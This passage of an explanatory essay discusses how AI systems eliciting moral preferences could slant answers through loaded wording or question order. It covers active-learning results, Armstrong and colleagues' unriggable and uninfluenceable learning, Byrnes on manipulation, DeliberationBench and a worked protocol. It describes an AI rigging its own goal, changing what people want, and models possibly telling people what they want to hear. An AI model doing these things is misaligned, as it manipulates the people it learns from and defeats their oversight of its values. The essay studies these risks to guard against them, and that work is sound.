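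But if the wording of the first question leads the person to choose the parent, the AI then looks only between 8 and 16 years. It asks about 12, 10 and 9, the person answers all three correctly, and the AI concludes that the threshold is between 8 and 9. None of these later questions can reveal that the first answer was slanted, because they all ask about more than 8 years.

Methods in actual use are less rigid, because later answers can outweigh earlier ones. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested two of them on simulated people. They point out that active learning relies on three assumptions:

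- The person's preferences are stable and don't depend on the order of the questions.
- The AI uses the right kind of model for how the person decides.
- The answers contain little noise.

The simulated people compared pairs of cases that differed in 3 to 15 features, and the researchers checked how well the AI predicted the simulated people's answers to 1,000 other comparisons. In one simulation, people first used all the features and then switched to only the one they cared about most. With 5 features and an early switch, the better of the two methods overtook random questioning within about 10 more comparisons. With 10 features and a switch after 20 or 30 comparisons, both methods did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, for the rest of the session.

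Active learning also lost much of its advantage when people decided by if-then rules and the AI modeled them as adding up weighted features. When people weighed the features the same way each time but made random slips in answering, active learning still beat random questions, but it had almost no advantage when the weights varied from one question to the next.

Loaded wording probably resembles varying weights more than random slips, since it makes one feature of a case seem more important. However, the simulated preferences changed at a set point, whatever the AI had asked. The simulations therefore don't show how active learning would perform with people whose preferences change because of the questions, and it could perform worse with them.

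Adaptive questioning also lets the AI control the question order, which may differ from person to person. Choosing questions at random takes longer but removes that control. A reasonable compromise would be to choose most questions adaptively and use a random set to check the result.

### Separating the writer from whoever benefits

If the people or AI writing the questions gain nothing from the answers, they have no reason to search for the most slanted wording. They still have opinions, though, and if most of the available writers share an outlook, their unintended slants will add up.

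Using independent writers also helps little if the AI that benefits can choose from what they write. The writers should therefore finalize the versions before anyone has seen real or predicted answers, and each person should get a randomly chosen version.

### Questions an AI cannot rig

Armstrong and colleagues define two conditions that would remove an AI's incentive to steer what it learns. The weaker one is that the process is unriggable. Let h be a possible record of questions and answers, π a way of choosing the questions, and V(h) the values that the AI adopts after h (averaged, if it is still uncertain). The process is unriggable if

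Σ P(h | π) × V(h)

is the same for every π, at every stage of the questioning. In other words, the AI can't change the values it should expect to end up with by choosing what to ask.

The stronger condition is that the process is uninfluenceable. This requires a fact about the world, outside the AI's control, that fixes the right values. Answers are then only evidence about that fact. If μ is a way the world might be and V(μ) the right values in that world, the AI's values after h must be

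V(h) = Σ P(μ | h) × V(μ).

Suppose a yes-or-no question has a plain version and a loaded version, and the AI thinks the person is equally likely to be any of four types. The AI can ask only one version. It can either adopt whatever answer it hears or try to find out how the person would answer the plain version.

| Answer to plain version | Answer to loaded version | Value if the AI adopts what it hears | Value if the plain version counts |
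|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Depends on the version asked | Yes |
| No | Yes | Depends on the version asked | No |
| No | No | No | No |

An AI that adopts whatever answer it hears has a 50% chance of hearing "yes" to either version, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because for two of the types no prior fact settles the answer. If only the answer to the plain version counts, each type has a fixed value and the process is uninfluenceable. The AI would then learn nothing from asking the loaded version, because people who say yes to it are equally likely to say yes or no to the plain one.

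Armstrong and colleagues prove that any unriggable process leads to the same behaviour as some uninfluenceable one, if the AI considers enough possible worlds. But the values in the matching process can be peculiar, so meeting the formal condition doesn't guarantee a sensible account of anyone's values. In the example, suppose a yes scores +1 and a no scores −1. The matching process assigns +2 to a person who would say yes twice, −2 to one who would say no twice, and 0 to the other two types. After one "yes", the AI assigns equal probability to +2 and 0, and the average is +1, the same as if it had adopted the answer.

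They also describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. An AI told to pursue whatever goal someone writes in an envelope in an hour can write the goal itself. If it is told instead to pursue the goal someone *would have* written if nobody had switched it on, writing its own message doesn't change that goal. For moral hypotheticals, the equivalent is to aim at the answers the person would have given under a fixed way of asking.

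The researchers tested this by turning the example of the child choosing a career into a small computer game in which the father stood closer than the mother. They stipulated that the mother's answer was correct. When each parent was equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", an ordinary learner asked the father to save time. It expected to score 5.2 but averaged only 2.45 when judged by the mother's answer. A learner that aimed to match what the mother would say made the longer trip to her and scored 5.0.

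To make a process unriggable, designers have to settle a lot in advance. Armstrong and colleagues note that a process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers can't correct mistakes as they notice them. They also have to define terms such as "asking" precisely. The researchers hope for a compromise that is almost unriggable but easier to specify and change.

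Neither condition restrains the designers. If they choose a loaded question as the one that counts, the process is as uninfluenceable as it would be with a plain one. The conditions also cover only how the AI learns its goal, so an AI that has learned without rigging that it should make someone content might still do so by changing what that person wants.

### Guidance or manipulation?

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of future AI systems that resemble the human brain, argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that nobody has found a principled way to distinguish manipulation from good advice. A general rule that forbids manipulation and allows good advice would help, but his current guess is that no precise and useful definition exists for drawing this line.

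He thinks people see an action as manipulated when its causes seem to lead back to someone else's free will instead of the person's own. But this treats free will as uncaused, while real desires depend on biology, upbringing and circumstances. An AI that understood people well would see all their choices as results of such causes, so the idea of manipulation might do little to restrain it. People also tend to call an influence "counsel" if they approve of it and "manipulation" if they don't.

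Byrnes then considers more precise definitions. One, which Max Harms suggested as a stopgap, compares a person's values with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing, and penalises any difference. This would discourage even a harmless conversation about the history of philosophy. Byrnes also objected that plain facts can change what people want. Harms replied that the penalty should apply only to changes in what people want for its own sake. On his view, an AI may tell someone that a shop is closed, but shouldn't tell them harrowing stories that change how much they care about pigs. Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated the objection, but said he didn't know how to build such an abstract distinction into the kind of AI he studies.

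The distinction would be hard to apply to moral questions. Reading Push may make someone care more about the person on the side track, or it may remind them of a death they would already have cared about if they had noticed it.

Other readers defended the line between guidance and manipulation in different ways:

- Some cases are clear, and people can consent to being influenced, as they do with a therapist. Another reader answered that some clients later feel that their therapist manipulated them.
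- People could tell an AI not to do anything they would consider manipulative, and to report borderline cases. The objection was that a skilled AI could lead someone, step by step, to approve of things that they would reject today.
- A change of opinion is legitimate if the person would trust their later opinion in advance. Most people don't trust the opinions they would have when drunk or addicted to heroin. The reader who proposed this admitted that what makes a change legitimate is still a big question.
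- With real advice, the outcome depends on who receives it. A manipulator who wants everyone to like pink ponies will adapt the arguments to each person, but everyone will end up liking pink ponies.

The last suggestion is the most useful for checking questions because researchers can test it. If an AI's questions move people with very different values towards the same conclusion, that is a reason for suspicion but not proof, since good evidence also makes people agree.

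Byrnes also considers an AI that has no stake in what people end up wanting. He rejects the idea because he wants AI to explain difficult new ideas, and he doubts that an AI can explain something well without caring whether the listener understands. This objection is weaker for brief hypotheticals, because someone asking whether to turn the switch has little to teach. They can follow a narrower rule of never choosing a version because of the answer it is likely to produce. The rule is harder to follow when people need background to understand the question, as they might with a question about living Neanderthals, because someone must then choose which facts to include.

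### Deliberative polls as a standard

Researchers can compare an AI's influence with that of a process most people would accept as fair, instead of defining manipulation. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls for this. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens answers some questions, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts and then answers the same questions again.

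Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting and chatbots. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six AI models. About three-quarters discussed some of the proposals, and the rest, a control group, talked about travel. The researchers then compared the average change of opinion on each proposal with the change in the original poll.

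The changes tended to go in the same direction. The association was statistically significant for both the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01) and the others (p = 0.02), with no sign of it in the control group. But while the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls, it was practically unchanged (+0.03) after the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, though they did not test this.

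Someone could judge question versions in a similar way, by holding a deliberative poll on an issue and checking which version gets answers closest to people's views afterwards. This would give a reason, independent of the writer's opinion, for preferring one version. It would also allow some of the longer thought that Armstrong's limits exclude, without an AI leading the discussion.

The method has limits, several of which Hewitt and colleagues discuss. Experts still choose what goes into the briefing material, so some of the question writer's influence passes to them. Polls go out of date, and all the data came from one country. The comparison would also mark an AI down for improving on a poll, for example by giving people a relevant fact that the organisers left out.

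The researchers don't want developers to train models to match the polls, because similar changes of opinion can come from very different kinds of influence. A poll also shows how deliberation changes average opinion, but deliberation may change a particular person's opinion differently.

### A worked protocol

Researchers can combine several of these safeguards. For example, they might ask whether a living Neanderthal tribe would have human rights, with answers from −1 (certainly not) to +1 (certainly). The numbers below are invented.

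1. Designers with no stake in the answer fix the rules before collecting any data. Four versions will count, each with a weight between 10% and 50%. If different weights within these limits can give opposite verdicts, the result is "inconclusive".
2. A supporter of Neanderthal rights writes a sympathetic version and an opponent writes a sceptical one. A third writer produces a plain version and one that combines both descriptions. Every version has an "undecided" option.
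3. Researchers give each version to 400 other people. This gives them about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.2 between any two versions, and lets them check the AI's predictions for groups.
4. A random draw decides which version the person answers first. They answer a second version a week later, and the first one again a week after that.
5. The AI predicts the person's answers to the other two versions. The designers allow for an error of up to 0.2 in either direction, based on its record with similar questions.
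6. The researchers show the person the two versions they answered, along with their answers, and ask whether they want to change anything. They record the reply separately, because it is no longer a first reaction.

| Version | Source of the answer | Answer | Range used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Asked first | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Sceptical | Asked a week later | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Sympathetic | Predicted | +0.7 | +0.5 to +0.9 |
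| Both descriptions | Predicted | +0.2 | 0 to +0.4 |

When the researchers repeat the plain version, the person answers +0.2, a change of only 0.1. The gap of 0.4 between the plain and sceptical answers is therefore probably not just noise, although one repetition is weak evidence.

To find the lowest possible value, the AI uses the low end of each range and puts as much weight as it can on the lowest answers:

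0.5 × (−0.1) + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.03.

The highest possible value, calculated the same way, is 0.59. The AI therefore reports that the person favours rights for Neanderthals, with a strength between 0.03 and 0.59. In the last step, the person says the sceptical version left out something important and withdraws their answer to it. The AI reports the withdrawal next to the range but doesn't change the weights, since the person might have withdrawn a different answer after seeing another pair of versions.

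If the sceptical answer had been −0.3, the lowest value would have been −0.07 and the result would have been inconclusive. The AI would then leave the question undecided if the decision could wait.

The designers' limits on the weights still affect the result. If they had allowed each version to weigh anywhere from 5% to 85%, the lowest value for the original answers would have been about −0.05, and the same person would have been counted as having no clear view.

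Another drawback is that the protocol takes 1,600 other people and more than two weeks per question. Armstrong's method would need answers to an enormous number of questions, so an AI should first work out which of them could change its decision if the wording were as slanted as possible. In the estate example, only two of the ten questions would need the protocol.
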